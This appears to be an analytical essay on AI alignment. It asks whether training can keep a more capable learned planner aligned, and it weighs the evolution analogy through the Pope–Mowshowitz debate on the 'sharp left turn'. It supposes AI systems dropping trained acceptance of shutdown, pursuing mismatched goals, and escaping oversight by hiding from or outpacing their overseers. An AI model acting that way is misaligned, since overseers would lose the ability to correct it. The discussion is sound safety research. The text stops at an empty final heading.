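# Whether an outer optimiser can control a more powerful inner optimiser

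## Outer and inner optimisers, and what it means to control one

An optimiser is a process that searches through possibilities for ones that score well by some standard. Some optimisers build others. Natural selection, which sorts organisms by how well they reproduce, built brains that learn and plan. Training an artificial intelligence (AI) system adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well, and the resulting network may also plan. In both cases, the product can be faster or more capable than the process that made it, and it can end up pursuing a goal that differs from the standard used to select it. Developers train and supervise AI systems that may come to outperform them, so it matters whether a slower process can keep a faster one pursuing the intended goal.

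Much of the argument is about human evolution. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that natural selection lost control of humans for reasons that AI training does not share. (A sharp left turn is a sudden broad gain in capability during which a system stops pursuing what its makers intended.) The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replied that insufficient control, whatever its cause, is enough for failure. They disagree partly about AI and partly because they use "inner optimiser" and "more powerful" to mean different things.

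### The 2019 definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the usual starting point. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function, which is a rule that gives each option a score. The system must itself represent that function explicitly.

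Whether a system is an optimiser depends on whether it runs a search internally, which its behaviour alone cannot settle. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but runs no search, since its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers likewise run no search, although training shaped them to make few errors.

A learning algorithm does pass the test, because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the network it finds also runs a search, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimiser and the network the mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is their opposite of "meta"). The plainer names are outer and inner optimiser.

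The outer and inner optimisers each have their own objective. Programmers write the outer objective, while the inner one is whatever goal happened to produce good scores during training. The inner objective can match the outer one on every training example and still differ from it elsewhere. Closing that gap is the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is writing an objective that matches what the programmers wanted, and even perfect control of the inner optimiser would not solve it.

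People disagree about whether natural selection meets the 2019 definition. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* argues that it does not, because nothing in nature explicitly represents fitness and because selection can cycle between traits, as it does with the throat colours of side-blotched lizards. Natural selection clearly qualifies under a looser definition, which counts any process that selects or adjusts another process based on its results as an outer optimiser. The arguments about control require only this looser definition.

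### A trained model that plans

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If planning lowers the error, these adjustments can add up to a network that plans, even though the training procedure doesn't specify planning.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a maze. The programmers reward an agent for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward, so the agent could learn either objective. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may still navigate efficiently but go to the nearest red object instead of a door.

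Why would an outer process build a planner at all, when it could tune the right responses in advance? The same paper has a small model of this. Suppose the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Let *P* be the optimisation power that training has to spend, in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining candidates. Training can spend *P* on ready-made responses, but then it must spread the effort over all *N* situations. Or it can spend some of *P* on building a search that the network runs afresh whenever it meets a situation. If a search worth *x* bits costs *f(x)* bits to build, each situation receives in total

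(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

and training does best at the *x* that makes this sum largest.

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 10,000 and *f(x)* is *x*². With 10 situations, the best *x* is 5, and ready-made responses supply about 997 of the roughly 1,002 bits that each situation gets, so the search hardly matters. With 1,000 situations, ready-made responses alone would give each one only 10 bits, whereas putting everything into the search gives each one 100. A more varied world therefore favours building something that works out its own answers. The model rests on simplifications that its creators call questionable, but the direction of the effect is plausible. This is awkward for control, because a planner is useful for adjusting to new situations at once, while training can change its policy only after it has acted.

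In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected inner optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the day. Language models that reason at length before answering have since made the idea much less hypothetical. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, notes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that the written reasoning of OpenAI's 2024 model o1 regularly includes doubts about an idea and attempts at another explanation. It is harder to tell whether such a model also represents an objective explicitly, as the definition requires, and its written reasoning does not show this.

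### Natural selection, brains and culture

In the biological example, inclusive genetic fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting help to relatives in proportion to how closely they are related. Full siblings share half their genes on average. If an animal gives up one offspring and this lets its full sister raise three more, the gain is 3 × ½ = 1.5 against a loss of 1, so selection favours the genes behind that behaviour.

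To a first approximation, natural selection is an outer optimiser whose objective is inclusive genetic fitness, though *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* calls it technically incorrect to say that evolution optimised humans for fitness. Plants rely on responses that selection tuned in advance. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do from what they see around them. Humans can also do things entirely new to the evolutionary process, such as building computers, and can decide not to have children. Few people care how common their gene variants are in the population, or plan their lives around it.

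Unlike the maze agent, humans have a third level. Natural selection shapes brains, brains learn during a lifetime, and people pass on some of what they learn as culture, which is the knowledge, norms and practices that spread through learning rather than genes. This leaves more than one candidate for the inner optimiser, and writers have picked different ones.

Pope uses "inner optimiser" to mean the brain's learning process. He takes its objective to be the mix of prediction and reward circuitry that drives learning, which does not include fitness. Mowshowitz's example is culture, which the outer process of reproductive fitness and survival fails to control. Others use the term to mean the reasoning of a finished mind. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes describes a tempting parallel between evolution, with the brain's algorithm inside it, and gradient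 descent, with the trained model inside it.

| Use | Outer process | Inner process | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | Natural selection | The brain's learning within one lifetime | The training run |
| Mowshowitz | Reproductive fitness and survival | Culture | AI systems that do AI research or produce training data for later systems |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Gradient descent | The search that a trained model runs | The trained model's own reasoning |

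The choice of which process to call the inner optimiser affects what counts as evidence. Pope says that evolution does not step in when a person fails to learn behaviour that promotes fitness. Mowshowitz says that fitness supervises, limits and intervenes on culture all the time. Both can be true, because Pope's claim concerns one person's lifetime and Mowshowitz's concerns traditions that run across generations. Calling both processes "the inner optimiser" makes the claims look contradictory. It is safer to name the process each time, whether it is the brain's learning, culture or the trained model's reasoning.

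### The sharp left turn

The phrase comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches AI risk. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that some AI system will eventually begin to generalise far outside its training, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. At the same time, its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the objectives its makers intended, would turn out to be shallow and would fail.

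His central analogy is human evolution. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Inclusive genetic fitness could not have been their motive, because they could not yet reason about anything so abstract. Their descendants can, but they invented condoms rather than adopting fitness as their goal.

Soares also proposes a mechanism. Training on almost anything pulls a system towards general competence, because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and those lessons share a simple logical structure. He compares this to a well that systems slide into. The shared structure does not determine what the competence is used for, and he sees no comparable well that would draw a system's objectives towards human ones. Growing competence also undermines earlier training. For example, a team might train a system to accept being switched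 off and find that it complies in every test. Once the system is competent enough to see that being switched off would interfere with nearly any objective, it has a good reason to abandon that habit.

His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same claim that year in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, writing that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." His argument emphasises feedback. A system with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the errors, but a system whose objective matches the intended one on all the test cases and differs elsewhere makes no such errors for training to correct.

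Neither man claims that the system must rewrite itself to become more intelligent. Soares says that self-rewriting is one route to a sharp left turn and that humans went through one without it. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later commentary, adds that the idea is a claim about the dynamics that would produce such a system, not just an observation that capabilities have so far generalised better than alignment.

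The human case is weak evidence. Yudkowsky himself calls it "our one data point", and a single case can show that something is possible but not how often to expect it. Hubinger and colleagues had likewise described evolution as an "evocative analogy" and only to some extent an existence proof. The argument therefore depends mostly on the proposed mechanism, which Soares says he is summarising, not arguing for.

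### Three means of control

An outer process can act on an inner one in three ways. It can select on results after the inner process has run, keeping or adjusting whatever scored well. It can intervene during the run. Or it can limit in advance what the inner process can do.

Natural selection works almost entirely by selecting afterwards. An animal lives, learns and dies, and only then does its number of surviving offspring change the mix of genes in the next generation. Selection cannot intervene during a life, but it does set limits through lifespans and drives such as hunger. In most species death is itself a severe limit, because it erases everything the animal learned, but humans can pass on what they learn through culture.

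AI developers can use all three. Gradient descent selects on results, as does a company that tests several versions of a model and releases the best behaved. A person or monitoring program that halts an agent mid-task is intervening. Cutting off internet access is a limit. Hubinger and colleagues suggest another limit, building many narrow systems instead of one general one, which would make training less likely to produce a planner.

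Selecting on results works only if somebody can recognise a bad result and everyone survives it. Yudkowsky bases much of his pessimism on the second condition: if the first serious failure of a very powerful system kills everyone, nobody can correct it in a later round. To intervene, an overseer (the person or model that judges a system's behaviour and can correct it) has to notice trouble before the damage is done. Limiting the system requires much less understanding of what it is doing, but makes it less useful. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing to stop somebody else from building something dangerous.

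The correction interval is the time or number of inner steps between one correction and the next, and its length matters for the first two. During training it is short, often a single batch of examples. Once training ends, the model's outputs no longer depend on the outer objective, and gradient descent cannot change the model until somebody trains it again.

### Control within a tolerance, and power by some measure

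No outer process controls an inner one perfectly, so the useful notion is effective control, which means keeping the inner optimiser's departures from the outer objective within a stated tolerance for as long as it matters. Mowshowitz has something like this in mind when he says that failure requires only that the outer optimiser not be "a sufficiently effective control". In the simplest case, departure grows at a steady rate and each correction removes all of it. The largest departure is then the rate multiplied by the time between corrections, and control is effective as long as this stays within the tolerance. If the inner process drifts ten times as fast, it needs correcting ten times as often to keep the largest departure the same.

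We can't say whether an outer optimiser can control a more powerful inner one without specifying how far the inner one may depart from the intended behaviour. Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carried less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. A bank that lets an AI agent move money would tolerate only departures many orders of magnitude smaller, so a system that met his standard could still fail the bank's.

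Whether an outer optimiser counts as controlling an inner one also depends on the period considered. By Yudkowsky's rough chronology, humans stayed broadly aligned with reproductive fitness for about 40,000 years of a 50,000-year rise, past the introduction of farming, and diverged from it only during a late burst of technology that included contraception. An observer at the time of the first farms would have been right to judge natural selection's control effective up to then.

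"More powerful" also needs a measure. Pope counts updates, and by that count a human brain takes billions more steps than natural selection in every generation. Hubinger and colleagues count bits. The two counts can differ, because picking the best of 1,024 candidates supplies ten bits of selection whether each candidate took one step of learning or a billion. Mowshowitz sees no reason to require a ratio of billions and asks only whether the inner process is "superior at the relevant optimizations", which depends on how well it does at particular tasks. By this measure, a chess program is far more powerful than its programmer at chess but no more powerful at deciding whether the computer stays on.

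## The case that evolution failed for reasons AI training does not share

Soares and Yudkowsky treat human history as a warning that a system's abilities can suddenly grow too great for whatever kept its goals in line. Pope replied in April 2023 that the human leap had a specific and rather unusual cause. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once humans had culture, some of that learning survived and accumulated. He argues that AI developers discard nothing on that scale, so we should not expect a comparable leap in AI.

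Pope says the young of other species have to learn everything from scratch, whereas people teach their children part of what they know. He likens this to knowledge distillation in machine learning, where developers train a new model on the outputs of an older one. Each generation gets better training data than its parents had, even if its brains are no better.

On this account, human brains improved smoothly, but the improvement made little difference until knowledge could accumulate, and then it made an enormous difference. Human ability would therefore have jumped without a matching jump in the brain.

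### The arithmetic

Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, an update being one small adjustment in response to experience, and that a generation lasts 20 years. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, so a brain makes about 1.26 billion updates while natural selection makes one. He then supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the stock of knowledge that later generations inherit:

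2 × 631,000,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 126,000

Culture would then gather information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

Nobody has measured these inputs. The calculation also treats one update in one brain as equal to a whole generation of selection. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more, because the brain probably learns by a better method. That isn't obvious, because a generation of selection tests thousands or millions of animals against everything that can kill them, while a person may learn nothing from half a second of experience.

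Natural selection extracts little information from each death. If one offspring in eight survives to breed, and survival depends only on genes, selection supplies three bits per generation along a line of descent. Sexual reproduction lets a population do better, because selection can then sort many genes at once. But on Pope's other figures, genes would keep pace with culture only if one generation of selection achieved as much as 126,000 brain updates.

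The share of learning that persists is less certain. Most of what a child learns, such as walking or a first language, her parents already knew, so relearning it adds nothing to shared knowledge. Only learning that is both new and passed on counts, and most people in most centuries can't have done much of it. Pope also counts only one brain, although a generation contains many, but people who discover the same thing separately add it only once. Small changes in these guesses change the answer a lot, as this table of culture's speed relative to genes shows.

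| Share of one brain's updates that adds to the common stock | If a generation of selection is worth 1 update | If it is worth 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 times | 126 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.3 times | 0.001 times |

The figure of 100,000 therefore deserves little weight, but it is much harder to doubt that people gained abilities faster than evolution could have produced them. They went from the first farms to spacecraft in about 12,000 years, or 600 generations at Pope's 20 years each, which is far too few for selection to have built those abilities into genes.

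The earlier history fits less well, because *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and its tools changed slowly for most of that time. If knowledge could accumulate so fast, something else must have held it back. Pope later allowed for this, writing that the store of wasted learning was necessary for the leap but not sufficient, and that other factors surely mattered, such as favourable historical conditions and a tendency to pay attention to other members of one's species.

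### Three conditions for repeating the failure

According to Pope, an AI developer who wanted to suffer a sharp left turn through the same mechanism would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an inner optimiser whose loss (the score that its learning tries to reduce) makes no mention of human values.
2. Give that inner optimiser billions of times more optimisation power than the outer one.
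3. Let it run freely, without supervision, limits or interventions from the outer optimiser.

In Pope's view human evolution meets all three conditions. The inner optimiser is the brain's learning process, whose rewards leave out fitness just as the AI's loss would leave out human values. He explains in a footnote that the third condition holds because evolution does not intervene in a lifetime's learning. A young man who is coming to prefer celibacy gets no corrective signal from natural selection, and the only consequence is that he has no children in the next generation.

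Pope compares evolution to an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc, whose cars sometimes explode because its owners fit armed landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers still have to worry about fuel tanks catching fire, but EVO-Inc's crash records won't help them with that.

He thinks developers would avoid the equivalent design even if they cared only about capabilities, because it wastes computing power. His evidence comes partly from meta-learning, in which an outer training loop prepares a network so that a short inner loop can adapt it to a new task. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner loop than in the outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance. He also doubts that OpenAI spent as much on tuning GPT-4's design as on the final training run. If he is right, moving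 all of the tuning resources into that run would at most have doubled its resources, whereas humans gained a factor of thousands or more.

Pope insists that the three conditions cover only sharp left turns with the same cause as the human one, not every way an AI system could come to pursue the wrong objective, so a system could meet none of them and still be misaligned.

Models that reason at length, which appeared after Pope wrote, make the second condition look more plausible. If a training run samples 10,000 attempts of 10,000 reasoning steps each before it adjusts the model, the model takes 100 million steps per update. But when an attempt ends, the model keeps only what gradient descent writes into its parameters, so the outer optimiser still controls what persists. A system that kept notes between tasks or gave its findings to other copies would pass on what it had learned through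 a channel that gradient descent does not control. Pope's explanation rests on human culture passing on learning in a similar way, outside evolution's control.

### Whether AI has already had its cultural leap

Pope says that developers have in effect already made the jump that culture gave humans. They put their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of small ones and discarding the results. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the earlier work would gain little. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, perfect reuse of all previous runs would add about 11 per cent to the latest model's total.

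The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit gave an obvious counterexample in 2023. If a user explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat, the model no longer knows it. A model that forgets each conversation loses what it learned, much as an animal does at death. This loss occurs when the model is used rather than when it is trained, and a developer who fixed it might get a sudden gain in capability.

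Byrnes made a related point in a comment under Pope's post. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself, also kept improving without new data and passed the best humans within days. Language models in 2023 had no comparable way to keep improving their own parameters. Byrnes expected somebody to find one eventually and saw no reason why the resulting gains should be gradual or confined to one field.

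Pope replied that this kind of learning works only where a system can judge its outputs better than it can produce them. A program can check who won a chess game or whether a proof is valid, but nobody has a quick test for which of two military strategies is better. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train reasoning models on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. Such learning did come to language models, as Byrnes expected, and it worked first where Pope said it would.

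Another commenter thought that AI might get a larger "boost from culture" than early humans did. Models have already read much of what people have written, but perhaps without enough understanding to use it fully. A model that crossed some threshold of understanding could draw on all of it at once. Pope's arithmetic doesn't exclude this, because it concerns learning that a species lost, while the model would be using learning that it had kept but couldn't previously exploit.

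Pope accepts that AI capabilities might rise very fast, because AI systems could do AI research or could seek out and refine their own training data. He thinks the first route bears little resemblance to human culture and the second a moderate resemblance. He expects neither to release an optimiser several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it, and he thinks developers can study both in advance.

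He also expects alignment methods to keep working under the first route. He compares eight of them, including training on human feedback, with eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic clash in any of the 88 pairs. He bases this on judgement rather than experiments, and urges researchers to run the tests. His main exception is methods that depend on a network's internal structure, which a new design may change. He is more worried about the second route, because a model that trains repeatedly on its predecessors' outputs could drift in ways that are hard to predict.

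### Ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs

A sharp left turn involves both a leap in ability and a change in goals, and Pope disputes the change in goals too. In the usual account, the ancestral environment was humanity's training and the modern world is its deployment, where inventions such as contraception mean that the trained desires no longer promote fitness.

Pope rejects this description. People learn from rewards and prediction errors throughout their lives, so nobody alive today learned in the Stone Age environment. Evolution supplied the brain's design and its reward circuitry, and each childhood is a new training run on whatever the child encounters. Ancestral and modern humans therefore differ like two networks of the same design trained on different data. A real parallel to deployment would require raising a hunter-gatherer to adulthood, stopping her learning,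 and putting her in a modern city.

The distinction is less clear than this. The women who took the first contraceptive pills in the early 1960s had grown up without them but still saw their use. Pope can answer that these women were still learning as adults. But so would an AI system that continues to learn while in use, so human behaviour might be a fair comparison for such a system.

Mowshowitz finds no comfort in the claim even if it is correct. He argues that if a system's values depend so heavily on its training data and conditions, and developers keep changing both, there is little reason to expect the next system to share the last one's values. Pope called this view baffling, because training data and conditions are how programmers produce alignment. Developers choose what a model trains on, whereas natural selection did not control what a child saw or heard. This is a real advantage,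 but only as far as developers can predict what values a given set of data will produce. Rejecting evolution as an example of trained goals failing in new surroundings also doesn't show that such goals hold up there, and evidence for that has to come from AI systems.

### Whether anyone understands the human leap

Pope concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and if that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then we have no reason to cite evolution when forecasting AI. After Pope's post won first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Kulveit disputed the first condition, that we understand the mechanism.

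Kulveit pointed out that animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young, and the young imitate them. Mothers influence their offspring through hormones and the conditions of the womb, and pass on useful microbes. Beavers leave dams to later generations. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another perform the same action. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex. He thought this was ample machinery for copying a parent's behaviour. That leaves the question of why, if passing on learning brought so much benefit for so little effort and evolution had produced so many ways to do it, only one species' abilities grew so rapidly.

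He suggested that culture is a second evolutionary search, which runs across many brains and outlives all of them. Once ideas spread to more than one new person on average, they can multiply and compete, and the search can find things like fire, language and trade. Earlier species may have lacked a particular trick rather than the capacity to transmit information. His toy example is a spell of exactly 128 bits that makes whoever repeats it 50 per cent fitter. A species could have all the memory and imitation it needed for a million years before anyone discovered the spell, and the change would then be abrupt. An AI system with abundant data and computing power might also lack just one trick, so this account is less reassuring than Pope's.

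Pope replied that the channels through which animals pass on what they learn are already full. Suppose genes add *g* units of useful information per generation, so that a species has *gn* units after *n* generations. A full channel adds a fixed amount *c*, for a total of *gn* + *c*. A channel that can carry more each generation adds another *k* per generation, for a total of (*g* + *k*)*n*. Only the second kind of channel changes the rate of progress, and Pope estimates that *k* is about 100,000 times *g*. A young chimpanzee that learns to crack nuts from its mother has an advantage that its genes alone would not give it, but the advantage is no greater than the one its mother had.

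Kulveit saw no evidence that the channels through which animals pass on learning were full. He thought it more likely that animals could have passed on more, but that doing so brought no net benefit. Pope answered that humans clearly are outliers in how much they transmit, and that he had never aimed to explain why. He argued that wasted learning could be one of many ingredients necessary for the leap, and AI development would still lack it. Kulveit complained that the theory was becoming harder to refute and less informative about AI. He has a point. Pope's argument still holds if wasted learning really was necessary, but it no longer explains what set off the leap, and the unidentified ingredient could be what Soares worries about.

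Other critics of Kulveit said the animal channels carry the wrong sort of information. A beaver that inherits a dam does not inherit instructions for building one, and imitation copies an action without the reason for it. Only language, they argued, carries general knowledge about the world. Kulveit thought this helped his case, since language is the kind of invention that could make a sudden difference. He compared it to adding modems to an old telephone line, which lets the same wire carry far more data.

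Mirror neurons are weak evidence for either side. Ramachandran (2000), in *Mirror Neurons and Imitation Learning as the Driving Force*, proposed that they drove a "great leap forward" in human evolution and predicted that they would do for psychology what DNA did for biology. The magazine Nautilus called the notion that a small change to one set of cells transformed an early primate "inherently seductive". Tramacere and Mafessoni, in *Action Perception Matching in Human Cultural Evolution*, defend one account of how the mirror system relates to culture, but only as plausible and as a guide to further research. Monkeys have mirror neurons but very little culture, so we can't infer how much a species passes from parent to young by counting these cells.

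Research on human origins supports part of Pope's account. In *Neuron-based heredity and human evolution*, Gash and Deane (2015) say it is widely recognised that two systems of heredity drove human evolution, one based on DNA and the other on information that passes between nervous systems. But Stout and Hecht (2017) describe a dispute over whether accurate social learning is unique to humans and how far it transformed them. Pope's account needs something close to the strong position, that cultural accumulation replaced biology as humanity's main way of adapting. In *Human Uniqueness from a Biological Point of View*, the geneticist David Reich asks how much of our adaptation is cultural and how much is genetic.

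It also matters whether genetic change or cultural innovation came first. Many researchers assume that a genetic change made modern human behaviour possible, and the archaeologist Richard Klein has argued for a single such change. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the possibility that cultural innovation led to the genetic changes instead. If a small change to the brain came first and abilities then grew rapidly, a small change to an AI system's design might have the same effect, which would support Soares's view. Pope's account looks stronger if culture came first.

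Evidence from living people can't easily settle the question, because selection has been reshaping humans in a cultural environment for roughly ten thousand generations. Kulveit compares them to dogs. Chihuahuas are tamer than wolves, but that doesn't show that domestication began because their ancestors had a hidden surplus of loyalty.

### Whether the human case is evidence at all

The remaining dispute is about probability, and Pope states it in those terms. Let *H* be the hypothesis that something general about optimising processes causes sharp left turns, in evolution and AI alike. Let *E* be the fact that humans went through one. Bayes' rule gives the probability of *H* once we know *E*:

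P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) P(not *H*)]

As Pope reads Soares, *E* is nearly certain if *H* is true and nearly impossible if *H* is false, which would make the human case very strong evidence for *H*. Pope holds that *E* was nearly certain either way because of how evolution is structured. If *H* has a prior probability of 0.5 and *E* is certain when *H* is true, Bayes' rule gives the probability of *H* given *E* as 1/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the probability of the human leap if no general cause exists.

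| *p* | Probability of a general cause after seeing the human case | Who might hold this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | Soares, as Pope reads him |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | Somebody who finds Pope's mechanism likely but unproven |
| 1 | 0.5 | Pope |

Mowshowitz answers with an alternative history in which civilisation took millions of years to develop, with slow and steady gains, and people consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes. Anyone who saw that history would surely worry less about a sharp left turn in AI, so the history we actually had should make us worry more. The logic is sound whenever *p* is below 1, but it doesn't establish how much more to worry. At a *p* of 0.7, the probability rises by only nine percentage points.

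Pope considers the alternative history close to impossible and says it would contradict nearly all his models of how optimising processes gain capabilities. Mowshowitz finds it easy to imagine a culture that honoured people for having as many descendants as possible and developed slowly as a result. But being able to imagine a world is poor evidence that it could have existed, so the thought experiment gives neither of them much reason to change his estimate of *p*.

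Kulveit's objection does bear on *p*. Someone might be 70 per cent confident that wasted learning made the leap inevitable, and think that otherwise the leap would almost never have happened without a general cause. Her *p* is then about 0.7. If Kulveit persuades her to lower that confidence to 30 per cent, her probability of a general cause rises from 0.59 to 0.77. Kulveit himself does not draw this conclusion, and he shares Pope's scepticism about strong claims based on human evolution.

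These calculations also treat the leap in ability and the change in goals as one event, though a person could reasonably give them different values of *p*. Only a species whose knowledge accumulates could have this argument, so any species having it must already have made some leap in ability. It need not have changed its goals, and *E* may even be false in claiming that humans did. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence made humans enormously more successful by evolution's own measure. It adds that if intelligent species regularly lost interest in reproducing and died out, we should expect to find traces of earlier ones, such as ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs.

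Pope also sets evolution aside because he thinks the causes it shares with AI development play different roles in the two cases. For example, more optimisation power produces faster progress in both. In AI this predicts that the present trend will continue, whereas in human history it predicts an explosion, because culture suddenly released about nine orders of magnitude more optimisation power. That figure is based roughly on the raw count of brain updates, and his own discount for what persists would reduce it to five. The only lessons about AI he finds in human evolution are ones that nobody disputes, such as that human-level intelligence is possible and that a fresh copy trained on different data will behave differently.

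Mowshowitz thinks this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. If a leading carmaker had fitted landmines as hubcaps, he says, that would be a good reason to trust manufacturers less. Pope replies that most facts have no bearing on one another, and gives the example of the dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear weapons. That example is too easy, because evolution and AI training both shape learners by their results and so have much more in common than dust and nuclear weapons do.

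Mowshowitz conceded that if the human path was sufficiently overdetermined, there is no reason to cite it as evidence, and people should discuss the mechanisms that made it so.

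## The case that insufficient control is enough for failure

Mowshowitz has another argument, which doesn't depend on evolution. Pope had said that a developer could repeat the human leap only by deliberately building an inner optimiser with unrelated rewards, giving it billions of times more power than the outer one, and leaving it unsupervised. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objects that failing is much easier than that, because a developer can supervise a system constantly and still fail if the supervision isn't good enough.

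He makes the case in a few informal paragraphs. As numbered premises, it looks like this:

1. The inner optimiser has more optimisation pressure working for it than the outer one has, in the areas that matter.
2. Nothing therefore entitles us to presume that the outer optimiser can supervise the inner one effectively or otherwise keep it in check.
3. Failure does not require supervision to be absent. It is enough that supervision falls short of effective control.
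4. So a developer who supervises, limits and intervenes may still fail.

The second premise is about the burden of proof. Anyone who claims that a system is under control has to explain why the control works, not just point out that some control exists.

### Why intent and a ratio of billions drop out

Mowshowitz sees no reason why it should matter whether anybody built the inner optimiser on purpose, since its effects are the same either way. He suggests that GPT-4 already contained some accidental ones, because a model that predicts what people write has to simulate people, who pursue goals. The example is weak, since a simulated person inside a model isn't the same as a model with a goal of its own. But he is right that intent doesn't matter, because training can produce a planner that nobody intended.

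One commenter who sided with Pope replied that intent matters because developers would notice what they had built. Pope's test, given in a footnote, is to look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the explicit outer optimiser does. An arrangement like evolution's would be hard to miss, but the test detects only processes that learn by changing parameters. It would not detect a model that reasons about a problem for an hour or reads notes that an earlier copy wrote, because neither changes any parameters.

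Mowshowitz also asks why the inner optimiser must be billions of times stronger, when being stronger in the ways that matter seems enough. He complains that Pope counts only the optimisation that developers explicitly apply to the inner process and leaves out everything else they do. For example, giving a model a web browser lets it achieve much more without any additional training.

The same commenter conceded that the exact threshold doesn't matter much, and said the important question is whether the ratio is so large that gradient descent can't correct the inner process in time. This is a better condition than a factor of a billion, but it is close to Mowshowitz's own. No fixed ratio captures it, because whether a correction arrives in time depends on how fast the inner process goes wrong and how much damage it can do first.

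Mowshowitz thinks failure doesn't require a lack of supervision, and adds that supervision by developers seemed to be lacking anyway. That last claim was an exaggeration even in 2023, when OpenAI and others were already training models on human ratings, but his argument doesn't depend on it. His own example of inadequate supervision is culture, which he says reproductive fitness constrained more successfully when culture changed slowly.

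### What the argument still needs

If we accept all four steps, we can't assume that the developer is safe, but it doesn't follow that the developer will fail. To reach that conclusion, Mowshowitz also needs the inner optimiser to have aims that differ from the outer objective and to be more powerful in ways that help it escape correction.

Many kinds of superiority do not help a system escape control. A tax inspector may know far less about finance than the bankers she investigates and still catch them, because she can demand their records. To escape her, the bankers would have to be better at predicting what she will check, hiding things from her, persuading her, or acting before she looks. Mowshowitz's phrase "in the relevant areas" can cover these skills, but then his first premise becomes harder to establish. An AI system could outperform people at mathematics and biology for years before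 it outperformed them at evading inspection. If Soares is right that different kinds of competence arrive together, the delay would be short.

The premise about aims is just as important. If an inner optimiser's aims exactly match what the outer process selects for, extra power only makes it more useful. Mowshowitz thinks an exact match is very unlikely, even if developers knew how to specify human values or what that would mean. He is probably right, but control within a tolerance doesn't require an exact match, so his argument also requires the mismatch to become serious as the system improves. He describes the alignment of current models as porous and imprecise, which he considers acceptable at their present ability but would find frightening at a much higher one.

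A mismatch can become serious even if the aims never change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, so it cleans diligently and earns high scores. If it learned that the dirt just ends up somewhere else, it would lose its reason to clean. In a second, more realistic case, an inner optimiser can reach its objective by a simple strategy that suits its makers or by a complicated one that doesn't. It behaves well until it is clever enough to find the complicated one. In both cases the good behaviour depended on a limitation, so a test the system passed while it had that limitation provides little evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

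A commenter under Pope's original post compared training to fitting a curve through a set of points. Many curves pass through all the points, but most of them are wrong outside the region the points cover. He argued that unless neural networks happen to favour the right curve, a system trained on enough imperfect stand-ins for the intended objective will probably learn something that fails in new conditions. He saw no reason to believe that neural networks have such a bias.

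In later comments, Pope argues that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so a developer would get an aligned system before getting one capable of destroying civilisation. He also attacks a popular counting argument, which holds that a model is likely to be deceptive because many hidden goals could lead it to behave well during training, while only one honest arrangement could. He says the same reasoning implies that an image generator probably draws a llama in its early layers and deletes it before drawing the picture the user asked for, because there are so many possible llamas. But networks that do this should be rarer than networks that don't, because every extra computation ties up parameters that could otherwise take any value.

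This is a good reply to the idea that a model probably has an elaborate secret plan, but it is less effective against the idea that the model has learned a somewhat different aim from the intended one. An agent that learns to go to red things instead of doors needs no extra machinery, and "red" may be easier to compute. So the premise that aims will differ somewhat looks fairly safe, but it is much more doubtful that they will differ in a way that leads the system to resist correction.

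### A toy model of correction

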